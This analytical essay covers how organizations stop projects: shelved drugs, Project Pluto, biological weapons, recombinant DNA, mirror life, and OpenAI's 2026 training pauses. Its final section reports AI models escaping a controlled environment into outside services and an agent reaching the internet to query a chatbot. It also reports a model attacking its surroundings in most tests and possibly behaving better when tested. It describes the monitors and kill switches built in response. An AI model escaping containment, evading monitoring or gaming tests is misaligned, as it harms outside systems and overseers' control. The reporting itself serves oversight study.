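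Flier had a stake in the company, so he isn't a neutral witness, but others remember the same attitude. In IMS Magazine's *Where the Data Leads* (2026), Daniel Drucker, another pioneer of the field, recalls people asking why anyone would want to stimulate insulin with yet another injection. Eli Lilly made a similar mistake when it at first walked away from a patent on treating obesity with GLP-1, which ConscienHealth (2025) blames on a belief that obesity was harmless.

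Pfizer's forecast about injections had proved wrong by 2005, when American regulators approved exenatide, the first drug of this kind, which patients inject. But this doesn't show that Pfizer gave up a drug like Ozempic, because natural GLP-1 survives in the blood for only a minute or two and patients would have needed a constant infusion. According to *The discovery and development of GLP-1 based drugs*, someone still had to engineer a stable version, and Lotte Knudsen's group at the Danish company Novo Nordisk took on that problem in the 1990s. Exenatide instead came from a substance in the venom of the Gila monster, a lizard.

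Pfizer also could not have known much about weight loss. Jens Juul Holst, one of the discoverers of GLP-1, explains in On Point's *The science behind GLP-1s* that high doses made people vomit, so early researchers used modest doses and saw only modest weight loss. The large effect emerged much later. In 1991, Pfizer could only have guessed that there would be customers without diabetes, though Bylund faults it for failing to imagine them.

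Bylund also writes that Pfizer's decision "certainly delayed" the drugs, though the delay may have been short. When Pfizer withdrew, the license stayed with the Boston hospital where the research had begun, and Novo Nordisk acquired it in 1992. Novo Nordisk's first GLP-1 drug, liraglutide, won approval in Europe 17 years later, in 2009. If Pfizer had continued from 1991 at the same pace, its drug would have arrived only about a year earlier, although competition might have sped up both companies.

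Pfizer was probably wrong to stop the project, since it had good early data and based its decision on a guess about what patients would accept. Pfizer bore most of the loss, because another company could pick up the license. In 2025, Pfizer stopped developing danuglipron, a pill that acts on the same receptor as GLP-1. Later that year, it agreed to pay up to $10 billion for Metsera, whose leading obesity drugs are injections.

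### What shelved drugs have yielded

If companies often stop projects wrongly, some of the drugs they shelved should be valuable. Public funders have tested this since 2012, when the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) began asking companies to list experimental drugs they had stopped developing, so that academic researchers could propose new uses for them. The companies supplied the drugs and their safety data, and the NIH paid for the trials. Wegner, Mount and Colvis (2022) review the program's first ten years in *A public–private collaboration model for clinical innovation*. Two of the three worked at the NIH center that ran the program.

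The NIH chose 16 projects, costing $1.2 million to $11.3 million each. Four ended because the drug didn't work in animals, and 11 reached trials in people. By 2022 one was heading for phase III. Wegner and colleagues concede that the program did not improve on the usual phase II success rate, but argue that it explored more uses for less money than companies would have spent.

The most advanced drug is ataciguat, which Sanofi had abandoned and the Mayo Clinic tested against a narrowing of the heart's aortic valve. The only treatment for this condition is to replace the valve. In a phase II trial with 23 patients, calcium buildup in the valve over six months was 69.8% lower with ataciguat than with a placebo, according to Mayo Clinic's *New drug may reduce need for aortic valve surgeries*. The effect is large, but the trial was very small, and reducing calcium buildup matters only if it keeps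 patients' valves healthier. A trial with 1,276 participants began testing this in June 2025, and its main results are due in August 2028, according to ClinicalTrialsFind's *Ataciguat for Slowing the Progression of Moderate Calcific Aortic Valve Stenosis*.

Other programs have also produced many trials and few medicines so far. *Compound asset sharing initiatives between pharmaceutical companies, funding bodies, and academia* (Hayes and Nutt, 2019) counts 13 clinical studies funded by Britain's Medical Research Council and 31 from AstraZeneca's own program. Most were small academic studies that found hints of an effect, and often nobody had the money or the duty to follow them up. One of the most promising drugs was saracatinib, which AstraZeneca had developed for cancer and Yale researchers tried against Alzheimer's disease. It didn't slow the disease, but Wegner and colleagues note that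 the long-term safety data let others test it for several chronic conditions.

The yield is modest partly because few of the drugs that companies have stopped developing are fit for reuse. A team at one large company reviewed more than 450 compounds that the company had once nominated for clinical development and found only 22 suitable for the NIH program. For the rest, the company lacked evidence that enough of the drug reached the right tissue, that it acted on its target there, or that the dose was safe. At another company, only three compounds qualified, according to the National Academies.

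Even a suitable drug may be hard to restart. Hayes and Nutt helped set up a collection of shelved drugs for brain research and found that some had no usable stock left. They had the paperwork needed to make these drugs again, but researchers first had to raise the money. For one compound, the Wellcome Trust, a charity, paid a manufacturer to produce about a kilogram. Hayes and Nutt also stress that the studies relied heavily on advice from the original company's scientists, who had to give it on top of their normal jobs. A company that keeps the files but loses the stock and the people has in effect abandoned the drug, and its W may be close to zero.

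Pfizer had more success when it handed over its shelved drugs along with money and people. In 2017 it put four of them into a new company, SpringWorks Therapeutics, which started with $103 million from Pfizer and other investors. Xconomy's *SpringWorks Spins Out of Pfizer With $103M* reports that a Pfizer vice president left to run it. Two of the four drugs have since been approved in the United States. The second, Gomekli, shrinks tumors caused by a rare genetic disorder and was approved in February 2025. Two months later, BioWorld reported that Merck KGaA had agreed to buy SpringWorks for about $3.9 billion.

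Lo and Bakker (2026) use Gomekli to argue that companies may have shelved other useful treatments. Bakker runs the Children's Tumor Foundation, which had approached Pfizer about the drug, so she knows the case well but also has a reason to promote it. SpringWorks chose four drugs from all those Pfizer had stopped developing, presumably promising ones, so the approval of two of them is little evidence about the rest.

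Pfizer may not have been wrong to stop its own work on Gomekli, because a drug for a rare disease can be an excellent use of a small company's staff even when it is a poor use of a very large company's. By licensing the drug and taking a share in the new company, Pfizer kept part of the value without having to store the drug or argue about it every year. The drug's supporters also had somewhere else to go. When another organization can do the work, this kind of arrangement is often better than killing or shelving the project.

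### Why nobody counts wrong stops

If a company wrongly continues a drug, a later trial or a regulator will usually expose the mistake, but if it wrongly stops one, there is no later trial to do so. The review *Drug repurposing* makes this point about managers who underestimate a drug. It says they may lose faith in the drug because a similar one has failed elsewhere, or assume that it will reach the market too late.

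A badly designed trial can also make an effective drug look ineffective. In irritable bowel syndrome and mild depression, as many as 40% to 50% of patients improve on a placebo, which leaves little room for a drug to do better. Nelivaptan, a drug for anxiety and depression, may not work, or it may have failed because researchers tested it against chronic stress, while its target in the body is most active during acute stress. Aducanumab, which Biogen stopped and then revived, shows that even data found after a project is stopped may not settle whether a drug works.

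Nearly all the stops known to be wrong are projects that someone else picked up and finished, which makes a company's record misleading. Suppose one company drops 100 drugs, ten of which were worth finishing, and keeps the rights to all of them. It will appear to have made no mistakes. Another drops 100, of which only two were worth finishing, but licenses both to firms that turn them into medicines. The second company will look worse despite making fewer wrong stops, and its managers may regret licensing the drugs. John LaMattina, who once ran research at Pfizer, told Forbes that the company had shelved many compounds that others profited from, a remark repeated in Drug Discovery News' *Pfizer spins out company to advance promising rare-disease drugs*.

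Programs for reusing drugs can't supply the missing count either. They mostly test a drug against a new disease, so a success doesn't show that the company was wrong about the original one. Quoted success rates for reuse also vary widely. *Drug repurposing* found some reviews that put the rate at about 30%, compared with 10% for new drugs, and others that found no advantage. These figures may mix shelved drugs with drugs already on sale, which are much more likely to succeed.

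An organization could estimate how often it wrongly stops projects by picking some stopped projects at random and paying for one more test of each. This would be affordable only for early projects with cheap tests. It would also need a fairly large sample, because if 10% of the stops were wrong, a sample of 20 would still have a 12% chance of including none of them. Few managers would volunteer, because the tests could only reveal mistakes that nobody had noticed.

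### What a stop does to the team

The people who worked on a project have most of what would be needed to restart it, and the organization also needs them for its next project. Shepherd, Patzelt and colleagues (2014), in *How Does Project Termination Impact Project Team Members?*, studied how quick and slow stops affected team members at the research subsidiaries of a large multinational company. *Emotions and learning from terminated R&D projects*, a 2013 dissertation by Warnecke, one of the four researchers on that study, seems to draw on the same cases. It covers eight projects in four subsidiaries, with four of the projects covered in detail.

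Shepherd and colleagues found that delaying a project's termination made team members feel worse, even though it gave them time to get used to the idea. They experienced the delay as "creeping death" because they could see that the project was finished but couldn't move on to work that would help their careers.

Yet teams learned more from the slow stops, which gave them time to think about what had gone wrong and write it down. After a quick stop, the company moved people straight to new projects. The bad feelings seem to have helped too, since people who were upset about a project tried harder to make sense of what had happened to it. Warnecke adds that managers who decided without consulting the team stopped projects faster, but the team learned less. Some managers also avoided calling a stopped project a failure, which made stopping easier but left less reason to study it.

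Eight projects in one company can't show how common any of this is. Warnecke and a second researcher judged people's emotions and learning from interviews, which involves a good deal of interpretation, and he says larger studies still need to test the resulting model. The slow projects may also have differed from the quick ones in other ways, such as being larger or offering more to learn from.

If the findings do hold more widely, people probably learn because they have time to reflect, not because of the delay itself, and a company could give them that time after a quick decision. Paying ten engineers $20,000 each to spend a month writing up their work would cost $200,000, far less than keeping a doomed project going for another year. The engineers would need to know already where they were going next, or the month would feel like more of the same slow death. If the company is shelving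 the project, it needs that month anyway, because a successor who has never met the team will have only what they wrote down.

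## Stopping work that succeeds because it is dangerous

When a project is dangerous because it works, no one can point to a failed test as a reason to stop. Each successful test attracts new supporters, such as officials who want to use the technology and companies that want to build it, while most of the harm would fall on other people.

The forward-looking rule can give a different answer when harm to outsiders is counted, and a successful test can widen the difference. Suppose a working project would be worth $1 billion to its owner but would carry a 1% chance of a disaster costing other people $200 billion, or $2 billion on average. Finishing it costs $100 million whether or not it works. If the chance of it working is 20%, continuing brings the owner an average gain of $100 million but brings everyone together, including the owner, an average loss of $300 million. If a successful test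 raises that chance to 90%, the owner's average gain grows to $800 million and the overall average loss grows to $1 billion.

If the chance of disaster were 0.4% instead of 1%, finishing the project would bring a small overall gain. Nobody can measure such a difference without taking the risk many times, so supporters and critics can keep disagreeing no matter how well the tests go.

Danger is also rarely the only reason for stopping. One way to judge how much the danger mattered is to ask whether the organization would have continued the same work if it had been safe.

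### Project Pluto

In Project Pluto, which began in 1957, the US Atomic Energy Commission and the Air Force developed an engine for a nuclear-powered missile. A reactor would heat air rushing into the front of the missile, and the exhaust would push the missile forward. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pluto* (1964) describes a weapon that could fly at three times the speed of sound, as low as 500 feet, for at least 24 hours. It could carry more than 50,000 pounds of bombs, and no country was close to being able to shoot it down.

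The reactor first ran at full power on May 22, 1964, in Nevada. *The flying crowbar*, a history of the project, puts its output at 513 megawatts, equivalent to 35,000 pounds of thrust. Less than six weeks later, on July 1, the Commission and the Air Force canceled the project. It had cost $260 million, according to the National Nuclear Security Administration (2013).

The same agency writes that Pluto would "deafen, flatten, and irradiate people along its flight path" before dropping any bombs. Chapman University's *Project Pluto* reports that officials considered the weapon too provocative because some of those people might have lived in allied countries. Supporters thought critics exaggerated the radiation. *Air & Space Forces Magazine* reported that engineers had reduced the release of radioactive particles enough that it would not endanger people on the ground.

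Congress had a different objection. The Pentagon wanted to keep spending about $20 million a year on studies and ground tests without deciding whether to build the missile. The House Appropriations Committee replied that the May test had proved the engine worked, and that there was no reason to keep testing it without a military requirement. The committee offered $1 million for "mothballing" the project until the military had a use for it.

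The next step would have been test flights costing $200 million to $500 million. The magazine pointed out that if those had succeeded, officials would have found it difficult to explain why they weren't building the weapon. Stopping before the flights was therefore much easier.

Project Pluto would probably have ended even if it had been harmless to allies, because the United States already had ballistic missiles that could do the same job. The danger to allies made the missile less attractive to the military. This danger mattered more than harm to outsiders usually does, because the US government needed the allies' goodwill.

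The United States has never revived the project, but Russia has developed its own nuclear-powered missile, Burevestnik, which President Vladimir Putin announced in 2018. SlashGear's *Why The US Canceled Project Pluto* suggests that Pluto may have inspired the Russian work and describes a suspected nuclear accident at a Russian missile test site that reportedly killed at least seven people. In October 2025, Russia said that Burevestnik had flown about 14,000 kilometers in 15 hours.

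### The end of the US biological weapons program

On November 25, 1969, President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons. The American program had "finally reached fruition" after 25 years, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare*. Military tests over the Pacific in the 1960s had shown that germs released from aircraft could spread over very large areas. Nixon added toxins to the ban in February 1970. The United States destroyed its stockpile within about three years but continued research on defenses.

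The decision followed a review that Defense Secretary Melvin Laird had requested that spring. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep the option of using biological weapons. Other officials argued that the weapons were unpredictable, since an infection takes days to disable anyone and could spread to the side that used it. The United States also had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. Biological weapons were cheap enough for poorer countries to copy, so American research might help others acquire a weapon that could threaten American cities. This last argument grew stronger as the program succeeded, because other countries had more reason to copy a weapon that worked.

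Nixon also had political reasons to stop. An Army nerve gas test had apparently killed thousands of sheep in Utah in 1968, and the use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam had drawn criticism around the world. Nixon could answer some of this criticism by giving up weapons that his commanders didn't expect to use much.

Nixon's treatment of chemical weapons suggests that danger alone wouldn't have led him to give up biological weapons. He promised not to use lethal chemical weapons first but kept the stockpile, which the military valued more than its biological weapons. If biological weapons had been just as dangerous but much more useful in battle, he would probably have kept them too.

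The stop held in the United States, with one known lapse. In 1975 a Senate investigation revealed that a CIA scientist had kept about 11 grams of shellfish toxin despite the president's order. This was a tiny share of what the program had made, but it had stayed hidden within the government for five years.

The Soviet Union signed the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which banned such weapons but had no inspection system, and then expanded its program behind a network of supposedly civilian institutes. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. As New Paradigms Forum's *Biosecurity, Biological Weapons Nonproliferation, and Their Future* recounts, Russian President Boris Yeltsin admitted after the Cold War that the program had run throughout it.

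Nixon's decision to end the American biological weapons program did not reassure the Soviet Union, the rival that mattered most. Ken Alibek, a senior official in the Soviet program who moved to the United States in 1992, later wrote that he and his colleagues hadn't believed Nixon. They had no way to check, and the Americans still had laboratories working on defenses, which can look much like laboratories working on weapons.

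Nixon relied on nuclear weapons to deter an attack, so the United States could give up biological weapons whether or not the Soviet Union did. Soviet cheating therefore doesn't show that he was wrong. Nuclear deterrence had limits, since a country can't easily retaliate for an epidemic if it doesn't know who started it, but an American biological arsenal would have had the same weakness.

### The recombinant DNA halt

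In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and put it into bacteria, where it would multiply. In July 1974, eleven scientists led by Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, published a letter asking colleagues worldwide to postpone two kinds of experiments. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would put DNA from animal viruses, including ones that cause cancer, into bacteria.

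Although nobody had been hurt, the scientists asked for a halt until researchers understood the hazards better or had found ways to contain them. They were worried partly because their usual laboratory bacterium, *E. coli*, also lives in the human gut, so an altered strain might infect people and spread.

The following February, geneticists met at the Asilomar conference center in California to decide how to resume. In *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* (Ornes, 2026), the historian Luis Campos calls the meeting "incredibly messy and human". Nobel laureates argued on both sides, and according to Campos, the scientists began to settle on guidelines only after lawyers mentioned liability.

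In June 1976, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued rules that graded recombinant DNA experiments by risk. Researchers could do the safest ones in an ordinary laboratory. More hazardous ones required stricter containment and sometimes the use of bacteria weakened so that they were unlikely to survive outside the laboratory. The NIH continued to prohibit the most dangerous experiments. Scientists who disagreed about the technique as a whole could now argue about which level an experiment belonged in.

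Danger was clearly the main reason for this halt, because the scientists expected the work to be extremely valuable and had no substitute for it. They may also have wanted to act before politicians did. The halt only delayed their work, and everyone who complied with it waited together, so nobody lost a discovery to a less cautious colleague.

Scientists seem to have observed the halt, but the rules became harder to maintain once laboratories were competing to make human insulin in bacteria. In 1977, researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, used DNA that the NIH hadn't yet approved for the purpose and had to destroy the results. In 1978, a Harvard team took its experiments to a high-containment laboratory in England. The start-up Genentech succeeded first, using a gene it had built chemically, which the rules didn't cover.

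As experiments continued without the feared harm, the NIH relaxed its rules. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, came to regret the halt as an overreaction. But the scientists couldn't have known in advance that the harm wouldn't appear, and a halt of several months let them find out more without delaying research very much. Grading oversight by risk has lasted much longer. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes to replace the nearly 50-year-old rules with a policy that covers all biohazards and still matches the level of oversight to the risk.

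### Mirror life

Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that mirror each other, like a left and a right hand. Living things almost always use only one form of each. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite form of each, and nobody has made one.

In 2019, about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met to suggest ambitious ideas for the US National Science Foundation, and chose mirror bacteria. Ornes reports that everyone found the idea exciting and that nobody there specialized in immunology or infectious disease. The Foundation awarded $3 million or $4 million, depending on the account, for work toward mirror cells.

 

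Kevin Esvelt, an MIT biologist who studies biosecurity, began to suspect that nobody had seriously examined the danger. In 2022 he took his concerns to David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist, hoping to hear that he was wrong. Relman then asked ecologists, immunologists and other microbiologists to find a flaw in Esvelt's reasoning, and none could.

Mirror bacteria are feared because living things recognize one another by shape. Immune cells might not detect a mirror bacterium, and the viruses and microbes that normally kill bacteria might not be able to attack it. It could feed on simple nutrients that have no left- or right-handed form. John Glass, who had attended the 2019 meeting, told Ornes that he "started feeling ill" as he realized where his own work on synthetic cells might lead.

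In December 2024, 38 researchers published a warning in *Science* along with a 299-page technical report, according to Axios' *Scientists call for halt on creation of "mirror life"* (2024). They argued that nobody should create mirror organisms without compelling evidence that the danger isn't real. Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life* notes that the signers included recipients of the 2019 grant. The recipients' change of mind carries some weight because they were giving up their own project.

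Other scientists doubt the danger. The biochemist David Perrin points out in BBC Science Focus' *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* that short mirror proteins have provoked strong immune responses in some animal studies, and argues that several common antibiotics should still work. *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026) reports that early simulations suggest few existing antibiotics would work, but that the evidence on immune evasion is less certain.

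Researchers can test some of this safely by exposing immune cells to mirror molecules. But a response wouldn't prove that the cells could defeat a living mirror bacterium, and making one to find out would create the danger. The condition for restarting may therefore be impossible to meet fully without first doing the work that was stopped.

By 2026 the stop seemed to be holding. Scientists writing in Think Global Health knew of no remaining research aimed at creating mirror bacteria. Several funders had refused to pay for it, and a UNESCO committee had recommended a global moratorium. In July, the United States Government (2026) prohibited federal funding for creating mirror organisms. The prohibition was part of a wider policy on dangerous biological research, due to take effect in mid-November according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight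 of foreign collaboration*. Privately funded work remains legal, and 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese article on the policy, reported in September that no government had banned mirror-life research by law.

Researchers have given up little so far by stopping work toward mirror life, which is an estimated 10 to 30 years away. Sebastian Oehm, one of the scientists behind the warnings, told BBC Science Focus that mirror bacteria are "not very useful, but very dangerous". He considers individual mirror molecules useful and not very dangerous, so researchers can stop pursuing the organism and keep working on drugs made from the molecules.

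Deciding whether to stop work on mirror ribosomes will be harder. Ribosomes are the parts of a cell that build proteins, and a mirror version could make drugs more efficiently, but it would also bring a mirror bacterium much closer. Kate Adamala, who shared the 2019 grant, would stop short of building one, while Ting Zhu, a molecular biologist at Westlake University in China, thinks they are worth developing. Oehm advises against setting the limit just before the point of disaster, because even a small violation would then be dangerous.

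### What the stops had in common

| Stop | What would restart the work | Who could check | Value of continuing at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Pluto | A military need, under the House committee's plan | Congress, through the budget | Low, because other missiles could do the job |
| US biological weapons | No stated condition | No foreign inspectors | Low, because the military had nuclear weapons |
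| Recombinant DNA | Better knowledge of the hazards, or good containment | Other scientists, then the NIH and universities | High |
| Mirror life | Convincing evidence of safety | Mainly other scientists and funders | Low for bacteria, higher for ribosomes |

Of the four cases, only the recombinant DNA halt stopped work that researchers badly wanted to do immediately, and it lasted months. These cases are too few to establish a rule, but they suggest that people will briefly pause work they value if they can see how to resume it, and will permanently give up work they have little use for.

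The 1974 letter also allowed work to restart in either of two ways. Scientists could assess the danger better, or they could contain the experiments without first agreeing on how dangerous they were. The mirror-life researchers offer only the first, because they doubt that any laboratory could contain a mirror bacterium reliably enough.

None of the four stops began with independent inspections. Each year, the new American policy lets a review body audit up to 25% of researchers' statements that their work isn't dangerous, but this covers only applicants for federal money. *Circularly polarized luminescence as a contingency assay for ‘mirror life’ bio-hazards* proposes a way to detect mirror life with light. This test might find an organism someone had already made, but it wouldn't reveal a laboratory still trying to make one.

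Famous cases like these probably make stopping look easier than it is. People remember Asilomar because scientists agreed to stop, and forget many attempts that failed. In October 1949, the Atomic Energy Commission's scientific advisers unanimously opposed a crash program to build the hydrogen bomb, and several argued that it could become a weapon of genocide. Three months later, President Harry Truman ordered work to continue, partly for fear that the Soviet Union would build one first. Some successes also go unrecorded, as when a scientist thinks of a dangerous experiment and never mentions it.

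Research that makes viruses more contagious has a more complicated history than any of the four cases. Flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in January 2012, but it lasted a year. The US government stopped funding some of this work in 2014, allowed it again in 2017 after adding a review process, and ordered another suspension in 2025. According to Huxiu (虎嗅网), the 2025 suspension halted 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable.

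## The pauses at OpenAI in 2026

A frontier model, an AI model among the most capable yet built, first learns by predicting the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents. Its developer then trains it in reinforcement learning (RL) runs, in which the model attempts many tasks, such as fixing software or looking up facts, and the training system adjusts it to repeat whatever scored well.

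OpenAI stopped some of its reinforcement learning (RL) work several times between July and October 2026. During an RL run, a model may execute code or use other software, so it can do damage before anyone has decided to release it. The models were capable, and OpenAI cited danger each time, but nearly all of the public record comes from OpenAI itself.

### The Preparedness Framework

OpenAI already had a written rule for stopping, which it first published in December 2023. The second version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), covers three abilities that could cause severe harm: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research itself. It defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

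If a model reaches the High threshold for one of these abilities, OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. If the model reaches the Critical threshold, OpenAI must also have adequate safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. A model is Critical for cyberattack if it can, without human help, find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems and build working attacks that exploit them. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target given only a general goal.

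For a Critical model, the framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. This condition for restarting is unusual because OpenAI hadn't yet written the standard and would write it itself.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from different parts of the company, reviews the test results and recommends what to do. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject the recommendation, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions. The advisory group works for the organization it is judging, unlike a drug trial's monitoring committee, and it can choose whether to consult outside experts. Under the framework, its recommendations should also be "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible", which may help explain why OpenAI usually stopped only some of its work.

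The framework lets OpenAI lower its own requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the other developer.

In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it had no Critical models and expected to update its Preparedness Framework before it did. In May 2026, it published the *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document that explains how the company meets new laws in California and the European Union and mainly covers models already in use. When introducing it, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation". According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness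 Framework in August. By then it had a model that might be Critical, so it had to write the standard while deciding what to stop.

### From the July breach to the first restart

During testing in July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a controlled environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that they also broke into four other services. The table lists the stops that followed.

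| When | What OpenAI stopped | Condition for restarting | When work resumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| July, right after the breach | Frontier models in research clusters that could execute code or use tools with internet access | OpenAI judged each job safe under new controls | Some jobs fairly quickly, others only after changes |
| August 7 | Work on the Astra model that fell short of stricter security rules | The work met the new rules | Job by job |
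| Two weeks, disclosed August 18 | RL training on the newest models meant for release | None stated precisely; OpenAI used the time to secure its systems and extend monitoring | After two weeks |
| Disclosed August 18 | The largest planned RL run | Evidence from smaller runs that the safeguards worked and the models behaved | August 28 |
| September | Training, evaluation and tool use for the most capable models | OpenAI confirmed that it had closed a security gap, and tested the system further | October 1, except for one model |

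The second stop responded to a test result, whereas the first responded to an attack that had already happened. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on August 7 that the company couldn't rule out that Astra, a model not yet released, had reached the Critical threshold. OpenAI had come to this conclusion the night before. Astra had played no part in the July breach. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that this might be the first public case of a frontier lab slowing a model specifically because of the risk of cyberattacks.

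OpenAI announced stricter controls for Astra and stopped only the work that didn't yet meet them, although someone reading the framework strictly might have expected all work on the model to stop until the company had finished writing its Critical standard. OpenAI could argue that it had specified some safeguards, as the framework asks, and that it had said only that Astra might be Critical. By the time it made a definite finding, on September 1, it had also decided that its safeguards were good enough. So the instruction to halt all development may never have formally applied, even though Astra was the kind of model it was written for.

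The two-week pause is hard to date. OpenAI described it in the past tense on August 18 but didn't say when it had begun or ended. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) places it after the Hugging Face breach and says it covered some of Astra's own training. The large run for future versions of Astra stayed on hold until OpenAI restarted it on August 28. Four days later, OpenAI was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

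By then, OpenAI had concluded that Astra was Critical. The model had scored perfectly on a public test of turning known software flaws into attacks. With experts, it had also found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and built working attacks from them.

OpenAI also reported that Astra behaved better than an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI took the hardest tasks from the evaluation that had led to the July breach and used them to test whether a model would attack the surrounding systems instead of doing its work. Sol, run without its usual safeguards, tried to attack them in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. This is a large improvement, but a count of zero is hard to interpret without the number of tests. If Astra misbehaved 3% of the time, it would still have about a 5% chance of passing 100 tests in a row, and an RL run can involve far more than 100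 attempts. A model may also behave better because it recognizes that it is being tested.

OpenAI released the model later that month as GPT-6 Astra, with tighter limits on who could use its most advanced cyberattack skills.

### The September halt

On September 20, during a training run, an agent (a model working through a task on its own) reached the public internet through a gap in OpenAI's network restrictions. It was supposed to search a stored copy of the web, but it sent questions to an outside chatbot. According to *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026), an alert went off about 12 minutes after the agent's first successful question, and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. The run should then have stopped automatically, but it continued until employees shut it down about two and a half hours after the alert.

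OpenAI had a safety case for this run, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system was safe enough. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the company as saying it had assumed that the model couldn't reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The model did reach the internet, and monitoring detected it, but the agent still had more than two hours online because detecting the access and stopping it were separate steps.

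OpenAI later gave the dates of the wider halt as September 20 to October 1, but it seems to have started several days after the incident. OpenAI wrote in its report that it stopped the affected run and "subsequently decided" to pause the rest. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, writes that OpenAI decided this on Friday, September 25, hours after disclosing that its agents had acted in unexpected ways on federal websites over the summer. If Condon is right, most of the halted work stopped for about six days rather than eleven, and the company's strongest models kept training for most of a week after one of them had got online.

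OpenAI gave two versions of its restart condition. In its incident report, it said it would resume after confirming that the gap was closed and doing more red-teaming, in which people or other models attack a system to find its weaknesses. In a statement quoted by Condon, it said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". The first version is better because an engineer could show that the gap was still open. But OpenAI didn't specify in either version how much red-teaming was enough, and it decided for itself when it had met the conditions.

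OpenAI stated in its incident report that it would not resume training the model that had got online, so under the usual definitions it killed that model and paused the others. A plausible reason is that RL reinforces whatever earns a high score. If the agent had done better on its task by asking the chatbot, the training might have taught it to get around restrictions.

### How fast a run has to stop

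The September delay was embarrassing partly because OpenAI had announced a time limit a month earlier. Under the August rules, if the monitoring system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams at once. If they can't show conclusively within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

This puts the burden of proof on the people who want to continue, much as under the Nunn–McCurdy Act, a weapons program is presumed to end after a critical breach. A pause wastes some computer time if the alarm is false, but limits the damage if it is real. If, for example, a two-hour pause wastes $200,000 and a real breach would cost $50 million if nobody stopped it, pausing is cheaper on average as long as more than one alarm in 250 is real.

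The limit was a rule for staff and did not automatically end the run if they were slow. The September alert probably counted as the most serious kind, because the agent had crossed the boundary that the safety case relied on. If so, the run should have ended about 42 minutes after the first successful question, but it lasted about two hours and 42 minutes.

OpenAI has since built a faster way to carry out the decision. Its *Control Room* describes a central system that connects all the jobs in which the company's researchers run models, and cuts off a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause. OpenAI designed the system to keep working when other systems fail, and to stop the models if it breaks down itself. The latter feature is valuable because the automatic stop failed in September and the run continued.

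But the 35 seconds start only when someone decides to intervene. With a 12-minute wait for the alert and 30 minutes to investigate it, the agent would still have had about 43 minutes online. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, describes rules from November that deal with the rest of the delay. OpenAI now trains its models without an internet connection, and if monitoring detects that one has reached the internet, the job stops automatically, without waiting for someone to check whether the alarm is real.

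### Draft rules for safety cases

On September 28, during the halt, OpenAI published guidelines for deciding whether a training run should go ahead. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes that the company require structured safety documents before continuing any frontier RL run. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes they will be hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings behavior nobody has seen before.

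According to 卜's Chinese news article on the guidelines, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, the documents must cover how the training discourages bad behavior, how OpenAI confines the model, and how it monitors the model during the run. Someone else then looks for flaws in the argument, makes a separate estimate of the risk, and presents both in a dissent report, which the training team must answer. The case goes to senior leaders, including a research head or vice president, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Each can veto the run.

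Giving each reviewer a veto can make them much more likely to stop a dangerous run. Suppose three reviewers each have a 20% chance of recognizing that a run is too dangerous. If the run needs only majority approval, they will stop it about 10% of the time. If any one of them can veto it, they will stop it about 49% of the time. They will also stop more safe runs, about 14% of them if each reviewer wrongly objects to 5%. This calculation assumes the reviewers judge independently, which is optimistic for three executives who work together and read the same document.

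Some of the other guidelines address problems familiar to drug companies. The leader of a training run is responsible for its safety case and for the response to any incident, and both count in performance reviews. Drug companies, by contrast, have often rewarded research departments for the number of projects they move forward. If a new problem undermines a safety case, OpenAI must be ready to pause every run that depends on that case. An outside auditor or the board's committee should be able to see enough to check the safety case's argument.

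Under the guidelines, a run should also pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time. This rule alone wouldn't have helped on September 20, because a staff member acknowledged the alert within three minutes. The 30-minute rule requires staff to show that an alert is false, not just that they have seen it.

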